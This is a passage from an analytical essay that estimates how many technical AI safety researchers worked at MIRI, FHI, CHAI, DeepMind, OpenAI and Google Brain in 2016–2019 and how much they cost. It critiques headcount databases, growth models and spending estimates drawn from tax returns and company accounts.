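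All the lists are cumulative. MIRI's has 185 names and goes back to its founders in 2000. At the end of 2019, MIRI had 19 researchers, its largest research team before 2020 and about a tenth of the number on the list. Adding the lists together inflates the count further, because Rice lists 199 people at more than one organization, including Paul Christiano at ten. Some people also appear twice on one list. For example, CHAI's lists the same person as both Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes.

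The lists are incomplete, so they don't set an upper limit. Rice lists six people at Google Brain, fewer than the eight to ten in Catherine Olsson's group alone, and omits both Olsson and Ian Goodfellow, who worked there in 2018. Ramana Kumar appears under MIRI, where he was an outside associate, but not under DeepMind, where he was employed. Rice expected such gaps, and AI Watch includes a warning that former employees and interns, whom most organizations leave off their team pages, are among the people missing.

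### Filtering by role and date

AI Watch's front page lists names without dates, but its database records when each person worked at each organization, if Rice and the other contributors could find out. The code and data are in the public domain, so anyone can download them and search the database with SQL. Each record describes a position and includes a job title, employment type, start and end dates, and links to the evidence, which is often an archived team page.

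Rice's database also has a column for the subject of the work, which would be the ideal filter if it were more complete. In June 2024 the database listed 9,061 positions, of which 8,928 had an unknown subject and only 49 were labeled "technical research". A count therefore has to rely on job titles. The following query searches for MIRI's research staff at the end of 2018.

```sql
select distinct person, title, start_date, end_date
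from positions
where organization = 'Machine Intelligence Research Institute'
  and title regexp 'research|engineer|scientist'
  and title not regexp 'intern|associate|advis'
  and start_date <= '2018-12-31'
  and (end_date is null or end_date > '2018-12-31');
```

The third condition, which excludes some titles, is needed because "research intern" and "research associate" both contain the word "research". Filtering by employment type would be a tidier way to remove interns, but contributors have not always filled in that field, and AI Watch includes a query for finding unlabelled interns. For OpenAI or DeepMind, the title filter removes managers and office staff but leaves every researcher. Someone then has to go through the names and pick out those who worked on safety, which is the same job as building a range from papers and interviews.

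Missing dates are the bigger problem. Of the 9,061 positions, 1,109 (12%) had no start date and 6,172 (68%) had no end date. The lists of people on AI Watch add up to only about 2,000 names, so these totals probably include Org Watch, a sister site that uses the same database for organizations outside AI safety. The proportions of missing dates for the six organizations could therefore be higher or lower.

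If a start date is missing, the query drops the person, even though they may well have been in post. If an end date is missing, the query treats the person as current staff, whether they still work there or nobody recorded when they left. A researcher who left MIRI in 2016 would still be on the list for 2018 if their end date was missing. FHI shows how common unrecorded departures can be. Oxford closed it in April 2024, so any FHI position without an end date two months later was incomplete.

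Year-end counts are more reliable than June counts. The database requires a full date, so contributors who know only that someone started in 2018 may enter 1 January 2018 and note in another column that the date is accurate only to the year. If that person started in October, a June count would wrongly include them, but a count for 31 December would be correct.

Because of these gaps, the names the query returns should be checked against archived team pages before they are counted in an estimate. The query still saves a lot of time. The database is good for finding people who never appeared on a paper and for tracing people's moves between organizations, which helps avoid counting them twice.

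### One staff figure for every year

In 2022, McAleese counted organizations instead of names and estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* raised these estimates to about 600 and 500.

For each organization, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess at its number of safety researchers. The guesses for companies were very uncertain even for the current year. In 2022, McAleese estimated that DeepMind had 20, with a 95% interval of 5 to 60, and that OpenAI had 20, with an interval of 5 to 50.

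The historical curve requires staff figures for every year, but the 2025 table has only one figure for each organization, along with its founding year and, for a few, its closing year. When a commenter questioned the early part of the curve, McAleese confirmed that the model uses the current figure for every year since the founding. The table lists DeepMind with 30 FTE and a founding date of 2010, so the model includes 30 full-time technical safety staff there in 2010.

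The 2022 version used a different rule, under which each organization grew in a straight line from zero. If an organization was founded in year *f* and had *S* researchers in 2022, its size in year *t* was

*N*(*t*) = *S* × (*t* − *f*) / (2022 − *f*).

The 2022 list shows 20 researchers at DeepMind and a starting year of 2012, so the rule adds two people a year. The table compares both models with the earlier estimates based on names and interviews.

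| Year-end | DeepMind, from names and interviews | 2022 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 to 4 FTE | 8 | 30 |
| 2017 | 4 to 8 people | 10 | 30 |
| 2018 | 6 to 14 people | 12 | 30 |
| 2019 | 9 to 18 people | 14 | 30 |

The 2025 model's estimate is at least seven times too high for 2016 and well above the range for 2019. The older model is much more accurate, although its estimate of DeepMind's size in 2016 is also too high, by a factor of two.

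A constant figure can also be too low. McAleese assigns MIRI 10 FTE for every year from 2000 until 2024, when he counts its technical research as closed. MIRI had three researchers at the end of 2014 and 19 at the end of 2019, so the estimate is more than three times the actual number for 2014 and about half of it for 2019. The estimate also includes ten technical researchers for the years before MIRI turned to full-time research in 2013.

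### What the rule does to the growth curve

Adding up the 2025 table by founding year gives the model's total for the whole field.

| Year | Technical FTE in the 2025 model |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 |
| 2015 | 56 |
| 2016 | 108 |
| 2017 | 110 |
| 2018 | 134 |
| 2019 | 134 |

The model's count of the field nearly doubles in 2016 because it includes five groups with that founding year, each at its full present-day staff. Two of them are the research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, which have a combined 24 FTE. In 2022 McAleese described their founding dates as rough guesses. A third is Owain Evans's group, Truthful AI, with 3 FTE, although Evans was at FHI in 2016 and the model already includes 10 FTE for FHI. A quarter of the 2016 total therefore depends on doubtful founding dates.

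The curve is almost flat after 2016 because the total changes only when a new organization is added, not when an existing one hires. It rose by 24% between 2016 and 2019, while MIRI's research staff alone grew from seven to 19. McAleese describes slow growth until 2020 and rapid growth afterwards. Much of the later growth is surely real, since most of the organizations in the table were founded after 2020, but the slow growth before then is partly a result of this counting rule.

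The same problem affects the growth rates. McAleese fitted exponential curves and found that the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. The rates are close because the model counts FTEs by adding up organizations, weighted by their present size, so FTE growth mostly reflects growth in the number of organizations. The 2022 model, which did allow for hiring, gave a growth rate of 28% a year for researchers.

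### The comments and McAleese's replies

One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high, citing DeepMind as an example, and suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organization at one FTE and let it grow steadily. McAleese added that this would be wrong for organizations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

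Another reader saw that the figure for 2016 had risen from below 50 in the 2022 version to above 100, and wondered whether McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If so, the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the new version included more organizations and used a simpler model.

The simpler model explains almost all of the increase. The 2022 list gives about 25 researchers for 2016 under the straight-line rule and 110 under the constant rule, slightly more than the 108 in the 2025 version. Organizations added since the 2022 list contribute only 9 FTE to the 2016 figure. So the revision isn't evidence that McAleese had overlooked people working in 2016, and it doesn't support the reader's inference about the current total.

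There are better reasons to think the current total is low. A member of CHAI wrote in the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the centre had about 18 technical FTE, not 10. The same commenter argued that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, which leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. McAleese accepted the point and considered adding a category for other researchers. Someone else thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30.

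Correcting these figures would improve the estimate for 2025 but make the estimates for earlier years less accurate. The 10 FTE for CHAI happens to fall within Daniel Filan's estimate of 8 to 11 for 2018. Changing it to 18 would also put 18 FTE at CHAI in 2018, and in 2016, when the centre was a few months old. A DeepMind figure of 40 would be even further from the three or four people who worked on safety there in 2016.

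The straight-line rule avoids the worst of this, and its 2018 estimates are surprisingly close for some organizations. It gives 10 researchers at CHAI and about seven at OpenAI, which probably had seven to ten. But it gives nearly eight at FHI, which had two to five. The rule only draws a line from an organization's founding date to a guess about its size in 2022, so it works where hiring happened to be steady and can't be used to check a count based on names.

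McAleese's dataset is still useful as a rough guide to the field in 2022 and 2025, the years for which McAleese actually looked at staff. Its list of organizations can also help find small groups that a count of the six main employers leaves out, if someone confirms when each group started. McAleese shared the spreadsheets and the notebook that draws the graphs, so a reader with yearly staff figures could replace the constants with them and redraw the curve.

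## Combining the counts into one table

The table below gives the ranges for the six organizations at three dates. The word in brackets is the confidence level, defined as before (about 90% for high, 70% for medium and 50% for low).

| Type | Organization | End of 2016 | Late 2018 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | MIRI | 7 to 8 people (high) | 13 to 15 people (medium) | 18 to 19 people (high) |
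| University | FHI | 2 to 3 people (medium) | 2 to 5 people (low) | 3 to 6 people (low) |
| University | CHAI | 2 to 5 FTE (low) | 8 to 11 FTE (medium) | 9 to 15 FTE (low) |
| Company | DeepMind | 3 to 4 FTE (medium) | 6 to 14 people (low) | 9 to 18 people (low) |
| Company | OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 FTE (medium) | 7 to 10 people (medium) | 10 to 18 people (low) |
| Company | Google Brain, safety as the stated purpose | 0.5 to 1.5 FTE (low) | 0 to 2 people (low) | |
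| Company | Google Brain, with robustness and interpretability | | 8 to 15 people (low) | |

A cell has a number only if there is evidence from about that date, or from both before and after it. Google Brain's cell for the end of 2019 is blank because the last insider's description dates from November 2018. Carrying the 2018 figures forward would be a guess, and people tend to copy guesses from tables as if they were findings. Later datasets can't fill the gap, since *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* uses a model that projects recent staff numbers backward.

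The totals and shares below use the first Google Brain row because it uses the same narrow definition as the DeepMind and OpenAI rows. They also mix people and FTEs, which matters mainly for CHAI, whose 8 to 11 FTEs could have been 12 to 17 people.

### Counting each person once

Adding the rows together would double-count anyone who appears in two of them. Jan Leike could be one such person, since he stayed on as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) after moving to DeepMind. Wiblin and Harris still introduced him with both titles in March 2018. The total of around 24 people in FHI's *Annual Review 2016* includes research associates, so it probably includes Leike.

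In September 2019, Paul Christiano worked on OpenAI's safety team, was a research associate at FHI and sat on the board of Ought (Bergal, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, 2019).

Counting people only at their main job puts Leike in DeepMind's row and Christiano in OpenAI's. If someone actually split their week between two employers, each employer's row can include part of an FTE, as long as that person's shares add up to no more than one.

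Duplicates are much easier to find in a single list for the whole field than in six separate ones. Each person gets one line, with their main employer, the share of their time spent on safety and the date of the evidence. Sorting the list by name brings most duplicates together. But MIRI's review of 2016 names Viktoriya Krakovna as a new DeepMind recruit, while Rice lists her as Victoria Krakovna, so a program that looks only for exact matches would count her twice.

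People who changed jobs can be counted twice or missed, even when every staff list is correct. Chris Olah, for example, would be on a Google Brain list from September 2018 and an OpenAI list from that December, so adding the two would count him twice. If the OpenAI list were from September and the Google Brain list from December, he would be on neither.

Someone who moves from one AI organization to another may still be new to technical AI safety. Jeremy Schlatter worked at OpenAI before joining MIRI's research team in 2019, but the OpenAI project that MIRI (2019) mentioned was a bot for playing the video game Dota 2. He was probably not on OpenAI's safety team, so his move to MIRI added a researcher to the field.

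Adding up undated lists makes all these errors at once. The 199 people whom Rice lists at more than one organization account for about 490 entries, so adding up all the lists overcounts people by nearly 300. About 35 of the 199 appear on the lists of two or more of the six organizations in the table, and Christiano appears on three.

Most of these overlaps come from people changing jobs, not from people holding two posts at once. The lists can also give the wrong employer. Rice lists Catherine Olsson only at OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone relying on the lists alone might count her at OpenAI for late 2018, when she was at Google Brain.

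### Shares by type of organization

In 2014 the company laboratories had almost no share of the field, since AI Impacts found that FHI and MIRI did nearly all the work that year. By the end of 2016 their share was substantial. If the estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 FTE applies to OpenAI and Google Brain each, the three companies had 4 FTE (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) to 7 FTE (4 + 1.5 + 1.5). With MIRI's seven researchers, the companies' share of these four organizations was between

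4 ÷ (4 + 7) ≈ 36% and

7 ÷ (7 + 7) = 50%.

If the estimate covers the two laboratories together, the share was 33% to 44%.

Adding FHI and CHAI makes the companies' share smaller and less certain. The ranges in the table put it at 20% to 39% of the total for all six organizations. The low end combines the low company figures with the high figures for everyone else, and the high end does the reverse.

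The next table repeats the calculation for the later dates. The staff numbers are the midpoints of the ranges, added up by type, and the last column has the lowest and highest company shares that the ranges allow.

| Date | Nonprofit | University | Company | Range of the company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 7.5 (39%) | 6 (32%) | 5.5 (29%) | 20% to 39% |
| Late 2018 | 14 (30%) | 13 (28%) | 19.5 (42%) | 30% to 53% |
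| End of 2019 | 18.5 (30%) | 16.5 (26%) | 27.5 (44%) | 32% to 55% |

MIRI's research team more than doubled between 2016 and 2019, but its share of the total fell because the company teams grew about fivefold. Most of the change in shares came before the end of 2018. The ranges for the companies' share in 2016 and 2019 overlap between 32% and 39%, so the table does not strictly prove that their share rose. But for it to have stayed the same, nearly all the company estimates would have to be too low for 2016 and too high for 2019. Google Brain's blank cell for 2019 counts as zero, and one or two people there would raise the company share by only a percentage point or two.

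The counts are small enough that one person's choice of employer affects the percentages. In 2016, one person moving from MIRI to DeepMind would have shifted about five percentage points from the nonprofit share to the company share. By 2018, one person made a difference of about two points. Daniel Ziegler had offers from both MIRI and OpenAI, according to Wiblin and Harris. If he had chosen MIRI, the company share that year would have been 40% instead of 42%.

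Classification decisions affect the shares more than any one person's career does. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit in 2018, and counting it as one would cut the company share for that year to 24% and raise the nonprofit share to 48%. Using the broad definition for Google Brain would instead raise the company share to 53%, and adding DeepMind's robustness researchers would raise it further. Counting people instead of FTEs at CHAI would put universities at 35% and companies at 38%.

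Counting the whole staff of FHI would distort the table most. If FHI's row for 2016 included all 24 people, universities would appear to employ about two thirds of the field's technical researchers.

### Testing the late-2018 column

Mindermann's hand count of September 2018 provides a partial check, because it found 37 safety-focused researchers outside MIRI. Subtracting CHAI leaves between

37 − 11 = 26 and

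37 − 8 = 29

people for every other group except MIRI.

The table has a combined 15 to 31 people at FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain in late 2018. OpenAI's range is for December, but its safety team had about six members in early autumn. Using six for OpenAI changes the combined range to 14 to 27.

The top of that range is too high, because it would leave at most two people for Ought, independent researchers and all the small university projects. The midpoint of about 20 would leave roughly six to nine people for these groups, which seems reasonable. The bottom would leave 12 to 15, which is also possible, since dozens of small projects had safety funding in those years. It is therefore unlikely that all four estimates are too low, but this check can't show whether they are too high.

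This check is loose, mainly because Mindermann and Daniel Filan may have treated students differently. Filan estimated CHAI's size in FTEs, while Mindermann counted people and could have put half-time doctoral students either among the 37 or in the separate group of 38 part-timers.

If CHAI had 12 to 17 people and Mindermann's 37 included all of them, the other groups had only 20 to 25. If the 37 included just five of them, the other groups had 32. The true remainder could therefore be well outside the range of 26 to 29. Filan and Mindermann probably agreed more on who worked at CHAI than on how to count them, since Filan was a student there and Rice lists Mindermann at the centre too.

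Also, DeepMind's fit within Mindermann's total is not independent confirmation, because that total helped set the top of DeepMind's range. The ranges for FHI and OpenAI came from other evidence, so their fit is stronger confirmation.

The table leaves out most of Mindermann's 38 part-timers because the company rows cover only people whose main job was safety. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese acknowledged a similar weakness, noting that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to an organization's FTE total.

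### Why the low ends don't make a likely total

For late 2018, the low ends of the six ranges add up to 36 and the high ends to 57. The total would be 36 only if every organization were at the bottom of its range.

The confidence levels give a rough idea of how unlikely this is. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the true number has about a 15% chance of being below a medium-confidence range and a 25% chance of being below a low-confidence one. Google Brain's range starts at zero, so it can't be lower. For the other five organizations, three with medium confidence and two with low, the chance that all are below their ranges is

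0.15³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000, if the errors are independent.

The total could still be as low as 36 in other ways, for example if DeepMind's team was much smaller than estimated and the others only slightly smaller. To allow for this, treat each range as the middle part of a bell curve. Half the width of a medium-confidence range is then about 1.04 standard deviations, and half the width of a low-confidence range is about 0.67. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. In the order of the table, this gives

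√(0.97² + 2.23² + 1.45² + 5.93² + 1.45² + 1.48²) ≈ 6.9 people.

The total is then centred on 46.5, with about a 6% chance of being below 36. The range of 36 to 57 has about 87% confidence, much more than any of the ranges that went into it. A 70% confidence range for the total would be narrower, about 39 to 54.

Uncertainty about DeepMind's headcount accounts for about three quarters of the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation). If the company published the size of its 2018 safety team, the standard deviation would fall by half, to about 3.5. Finding out whether MIRI had 13 or 15 researchers would make almost no difference.

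The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. MIRI (2018) acknowledged that its budget model had the same flaw, since it treated uncertain inputs as independent when they sometimes weren't. The model's range for 2019 spending was $4.4 million to $5.5 million, but actual spending was around $6 million. Other mistakes could explain that miss, but ranges are often too narrow because their inputs rise together.

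The staff estimates could also all be wrong in the same direction. Someone who uses too strict a definition of safety research will undercount at every organization, and so will someone who relies on published papers when all the teams have just hired. In the extreme case, where all six errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add up to about 13.5, and confidence in the range of 36 to 57 falls from 87% to about 56%.

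Other errors cancel out in the total. If a researcher who worked mainly at DeepMind is counted under FHI, FHI's row is too high by one and DeepMind's is too low by one. Doubts about who employed someone therefore affect the shares more than the estimated size of the field.

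## How missing company budgets distort comparisons

Comparing parts of the field by spending is harder than comparing them by headcount, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain never published budgets for their safety teams. Anyone adding up the total has to leave the companies out, as Larks mostly did, or assume a cost for each researcher, as Farquhar did. Either choice can change which kind of research seems to get the most support.

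### What the public accounts show

OpenAI's accounts are the more detailed of the two sets that exist. As a nonprofit, it had to file Form 990, the same public tax return that MIRI files. The figures below come from Siviq's copy of the 2016 return and from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which covers 2018. The last three rows show spending per employee.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
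| Total spending | $11.2 million | $51.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $7.1 million | $15.4 million |
| Cloud computing | $2.3 million | $30.6 million |
| Employees | 52 | 113 |
| Pay and benefits per employee | $136,000 | $136,000 |
| Cloud computing per employee | $45,000 | $271,000 |
| Total spending per employee | $216,000 | $456,000 |

Charities report their spending on each of their three largest programmes on Form 990. OpenAI listed only one programme on its *Form 990* for 2016, at $10.6 million, and only one for 2017, at $28.5 million. If OpenAI had reported safety as a separate programme, the amount it spent on safety would be public.

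OpenAI did list "building a safety team" among its achievements for 2016. Its description of 2018 mentions a robot hand, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and testimony to Congress, but not the safety team, which had grown to seven to ten people by the end of that year. The descriptions are therefore poor evidence even of whether a team existed.

The 2018 return allows only a very rough estimate of the team's cost. At average pay and benefits, seven to ten people would have cost $1.0 million to $1.4 million. If an average share of all other spending, including cloud computing, is added for each person, the total rises to between $3.2 million and $4.6 million. The safety researchers may have used much less computing than the people training the Dota 2 system, but the return does not list computing costs by project.

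Counting all of OpenAI's spending as safety spending would be a much worse mistake, because its 2018 total was nearly 14 times what MIRI spent that year. AI Watch lists everyone at OpenAI, which creates the same problem for headcounts.

The form also lists the pay of two safety researchers. Dario Amodei, who led the safety team and was a research director, received about $400,000 in pay and benefits in 2018. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists about $431,000 for Chris Olah in 2019, nearly a third of it from related organizations. Each amount is about three times the average cost of an OpenAI employee in 2018. Both are probably too high for a typical member of the team, since the form names only the highest-paid employees.

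OpenAI's returns are much less useful from 2019 onwards because they leave out the spending of the new capped-profit partnership, to which most employees had moved. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, and ProPublica lists its ordinary wages as minus $1.3 million, possibly because the nonprofit charged some earlier costs to the partnership. OpenAI's safety team was growing at the time, although the returns alone could suggest that the organization had almost closed.

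DeepMind had to file yearly accounts with Companies House, the UK's register of companies. In its 2016 accounts, it described its business as machine-learning research and technical services to other companies. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that DeepMind spent £104.7 million that year on "staff costs and other related costs", more than twice as much as in 2015. That category also includes travel, hardware and software, so Business Insider's *DeepMind's financials hint just how much tech giants are willing to spend* (2017) concluded that it was impossible to tell how much DeepMind paid its staff.

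Press reports of these accounts disagree about DeepMind's loss for 2016. Business Insider gave it as £164 million and Quartz as £123.5 million. The difference is almost exactly DeepMind's revenue of £40.2 million, so the larger number is probably total spending, not the loss.

For 2019, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reports £468 million in staff and related costs and about 1,000 employees, or £468,000 per employee. Dividing DeepMind's total administration expenses of £717 million by the same number of employees gives £717,000. If 9 to 18 safety researchers each cost an average amount, the team's budget was between £4.2 million and £12.9 million. That range may be too narrow, because the employee count dates from when the accounts came out, well after the end of 2019, and some of DeepMind's leading scientists earned more than $1 million a year, which raises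 the average.

Google Brain filed no accounts because it was part of Google. Farquhar could not have used DeepMind's 2016 accounts either, because he published his survey on 20 February 2017 and DeepMind did not file those accounts until 2 October, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*.

### Assuming a cost per researcher

Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including pay, overheads and computing. He called this approximation very loose.

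His staff estimates for the end of 2016 come to about 5.5 FTE at the three companies, if the range of 0.5 to 1.5 FTE applies to OpenAI and Google Brain each. MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. If each company researcher cost *c* dollars, the companies' share of the combined spending was

5.5*c* ÷ (5.5*c* + 1,750,000).

The table shows how much the result depends on *c*.

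| Basis for the comparison | Companies | MIRI | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published budgets only | Nothing | $1.75 million | 0% |
| Number of researchers | 5.5 FTE | 7 people | 44% |
| $150,000 per company researcher | $0.83 million | $1.75 million | 32% |
| $300,000 per company researcher | $1.65 million | $1.75 million | 49% |
| $1 million per company researcher | $5.5 million | $1.75 million | 76% |

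All five rows describe the same dozen or so people. MIRI spent $250,000 per researcher, and if the companies spent the same, their share of spending would equal their 44% share of researchers. Assuming a higher cost per researcher makes their share of spending larger than that, and assuming a lower one makes it smaller. Farquhar's $300,000 gives a result close to their share of researchers only because it is close to MIRI's average.

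Uncertainty about the number of company researchers affects the companies' share less than uncertainty about the cost of each one. At $300,000 per FTE, the share would be 41% with 4 FTE instead of 5.5, and 55% with 7 FTE, a range of 14 percentage points. Raising the cost per FTE from $150,000 to $1 million raises the share by 44 points.

### Was $300,000 a reasonable guess?

The best evidence from the period suggests that Farquhar's figure, which was supposed to cover an office and computing as well as pay, was somewhat low. The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, a report on OpenAI's 2016 tax return, put the pay of AI specialists with little or no industry experience at $300,000 to $500,000 a year, including company shares.

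OpenAI probably spent less per safety researcher than the other two. It was a nonprofit, and its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told the reporters that he had turned down offers of several times as much elsewhere. Sutskever still received $1.9 million in 2016, but nobody else listed on OpenAI's tax return for that year earned as much as $1 million. An average of $1 million per safety researcher would therefore have been very high for OpenAI in 2016, unless the team used a lot of computing power.

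Amodei joined in about July 2016 and is not among the five highest-paid ordinary employees listed on OpenAI's 2016 tax return, the lowest-paid of whom earned $172,917. So he earned at most about that much in half a year, or roughly $350,000 a year. This is only an upper limit, but it suggests that $300,000 was roughly right for OpenAI, at least before computing costs.

A range of $300,000 to $500,000 per researcher seems reasonable for all three companies together. It puts their share between 49% and 61%.

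### Staff at the end of the year and money spent during it

Farquhar tried to count money in the year when the work took place, but he gave the companies' staff numbers only for the end of 2016. Multiplying those numbers by a full year's cost per person overstates what the companies spent that year.

DeepMind's late hiring makes the difference large. Suppose that one of its 3.5 FTE worked there all year and the other 2.5 started at the beginning of December. If the other two laboratories had one FTE each throughout the year, the three companies had

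1 + (2.5 × 1/12) + 2 ≈ 3.2 FTE-years.

At $300,000 per researcher, they spent about $0.96 million and their share was 35%, not 49%. At $500,000 per researcher, their share was 48%. The share therefore depends about as much on when DeepMind's researchers started as on what DeepMind paid them.

The $1.65 million is a better guide to what the companies would spend in 2017 if they hired nobody else. It shouldn't appear beside MIRI's actual 2016 spending without a note explaining the difference.

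### Is MIRI's $1.75 million right?

The survey gives $1.75 million both as MIRI's budget for 2016 and as the combined spending of MIRI and FHI in 2014. The repetition is probably a coincidence rather than a copying mistake, because Larks gave the same figure for 2016 and it fits the gradual rise in MIRI's spending from 2015 to 2017. But Larks and Farquhar may both have got the figure from MIRI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than audited accounts would be.

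A moderate error in the figure for MIRI's spending would make little difference. At $300,000 per researcher, the companies' share would be 52% if MIRI spent $1.5 million and 45% if it spent $2 million.

A larger problem is that MIRI's $1.75 million paid for everything it did, including fundraising, administration and writing for the public, while the companies' total covers only the researchers who worked on safety, with an allowance for overheads. That total leaves out OpenAI's communications staff and DeepMind's lawyers, but MIRI's budget includes their equivalents. Counting only MIRI's technical research and its direct overheads would reduce MIRI's share of the total.

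### How the errors affect the balance between theory and machine learning

Readers can easily treat spending by type of organization as a proxy for spending by type of research. MIRI's early work was mostly mathematical theory, whereas the company teams worked with machine-learning systems. The match is imperfect, because MIRI hired engineers from 2017 and much of CHAI's research was also machine learning. Still, underestimating company spending will usually make machine-learning safety look more neglected than it was.

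Leaving out the companies roughly doubles MIRI's apparent share of the money. Larks's figures for 2019 are $6.0 million for MIRI and $2.0 million for CHAI, which gives MIRI 75% of the total. The company teams had about 27 or 28 people at the end of that year, using the middle of each range. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $8.3 million a year, more than MIRI and CHAI combined. Including the company teams reduces MIRI's share to 37%. A donor who saw only the published budgets might decide that theory already had most of the money and therefore give to machine-learning research, even though company teams were already doing a lot of it.

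Filling in missing company budgets with estimated costs can instead exaggerate the companies' share of the work, because higher pay looks like more effort. If each company researcher is assumed to cost $1 million, machine-learning work at the companies would seem to receive three times as much attention as MIRI's work, even though MIRI had more researchers.

Changing the assumed cost per researcher could reverse the order of the two largest groups in 2016 by spending. At $300,000 each, DeepMind's 3.5 full-time-equivalent researchers would cost $1.05 million a year, well below MIRI's budget. Above $500,000 each, DeepMind would spend more than MIRI, despite having half as many researchers. AI Impacts called MIRI's research programme the largest coherent one in the field and recommended developing more research leaders for the problems in *Concrete Problems* and other agendas. Researcher counts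 support that recommendation better than spending does, because they don't depend on a guess about salaries.

### When a researcher changes jobs

The spending total also rose when researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to the companies. In Farquhar's model, someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, even if their research stayed the same.

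The size of this effect depends on the person's previous position. An average MIRI researcher who moved to a company would add only $50,000 to the total, because their assumed cost would rise from $250,000 to $300,000. Farquhar's tenfold increase implies an earlier cost of about $30,000, which is closer to what a doctoral student might receive.

Suppose that three researchers who each cost $100,000 moved to the companies in 2016 and that their old employers did not replace them. Total spending would rise by $600,000 a year without adding a single researcher. The survey's estimate for the whole field rose from $3.28 million to $6.56 million that year, so those three moves would account for 18% of the growth.

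If their old employers did replace them, the field would gain three people. The new people would work at the nonprofits, but most of the new spending would be at the companies, so someone looking only at spending would probably credit the companies with recruiting them.

When researchers change employers, machine-learning work also appears to grow at the expense of theory. Sometimes this is correct, because a researcher may change subject when they move. Checking requires comparing what the person worked on before and after the move, since the change in salary is the same whether or not they changed subject.

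Researchers moving between companies also distort a total that uses only public accounts. Olah's pay at OpenAI appears on its 2019 tax return, but his earlier pay at Google Brain was never public. His move in late 2018 therefore adds several hundred thousand dollars to published safety spending without adding anyone to the field.

### Computing costs

Farquhar's $300,000 includes the cost of computing power, but computing is a very small part of a budget for mathematical research. Machine-learning experiments need computers, so including their cost makes sense if the aim is to measure all the resources the field uses. But a team can then appear to double its effort by training a larger model.

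OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose from $45,000 per employee in 2016 to $271,000 in 2018. If safety researchers used an average amount, computing would have taken up 90% of Farquhar's $300,000 by 2018. Adding Amodei's pay and an average share of OpenAI's other costs would bring his total cost to about $720,000, so a team average that was unrealistic in 2016 was more plausible by 2018. Using $300,000 for every year would hide this change, while raising the figure each year would make the companies seem to be doing more safety research even if no one joined.

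Leaving out computing costs for all organizations gives a better comparison of research effort, because it compares MIRI's pay and overheads with the companies' pay and overheads. Salaries still differ, so a count of researchers is a better measure if one is available.

A theory group that reports no computing costs may not need any computing, but a company safety team with no published budget may be using equipment worth more than its salaries. Treating both as zero understates the resources behind machine-learning work.

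### Did donors need the companies' budgets?

Larks's reviews reasonably omitted the companies' budgets, since DeepMind's safety spending would not have helped a donor choose between MIRI and CHAI. Company spending still matters to a donor deciding whether to support technical safety research at all, or which kind. If the value of another researcher falls as the field grows, it falls regardless of who pays the existing researchers. A donor thinking of funding work on learning from human feedback, for example, would want to know that DeepMind and OpenAI already had people working on it. How many people there were and what they worked on would be more useful to know than their salaries.

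Farquhar raised a different objection to headcounts in a footnote to the survey, where he wrote that a researcher at DeepMind might conceivably be ten times as valuable as the same researcher elsewhere. Access to large experiments and to the people building the most capable systems could plausibly make such a difference. If he was right, a headcount would miss a large increase in useful research when someone moved from MIRI to DeepMind, and high spending on company teams might reflect their importance better than their size does.

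A factor of ten would make the companies' 5.5 FTE equal to 55 researchers at MIRI, or 89% of the combined total. Farquhar offered it only as a possibility and had no measurements of what researchers achieved in either place. Pay is also weak evidence for it. A company might pay a machine-learning expert $500,000 because a competitor would do the same, even if that person's safety research was no better. MIRI's mathematicians might have been worth less to a technology company but just as useful for safety, depending on which approach turns out to work.

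Anyone who believes company researchers achieve more can give them a higher weight, but that weight should be separate from their cost. Otherwise, a pay rise at DeepMind would count as an improvement in its research.

### Disclosure since 2020

Companies still do not publish safety budgets that would make these guesses unnecessary. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to find out how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (which Mint also published, as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), gives a total of 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 employees.

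The companies had declined to provide numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work. Researchers had done much the same by hand for the years before 2020.

Its definition was far broader than technical safety research. It included security and work to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, and it allowed for people with general titles such as "member of technical staff". It also included temporary fellows and people who reported software faults for rewards, some of whom may not have been full-time employees. Olson acknowledged that the search had probably missed some relevant staff.

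OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low but did not offer alternatives. Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its main teams, and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people left out many whose job was to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is plausible, since outsiders also had difficulty counting safety staff at Google Brain in 2018. But no one can check it unless Anthropic says what it counts as safety work and how many people do it.

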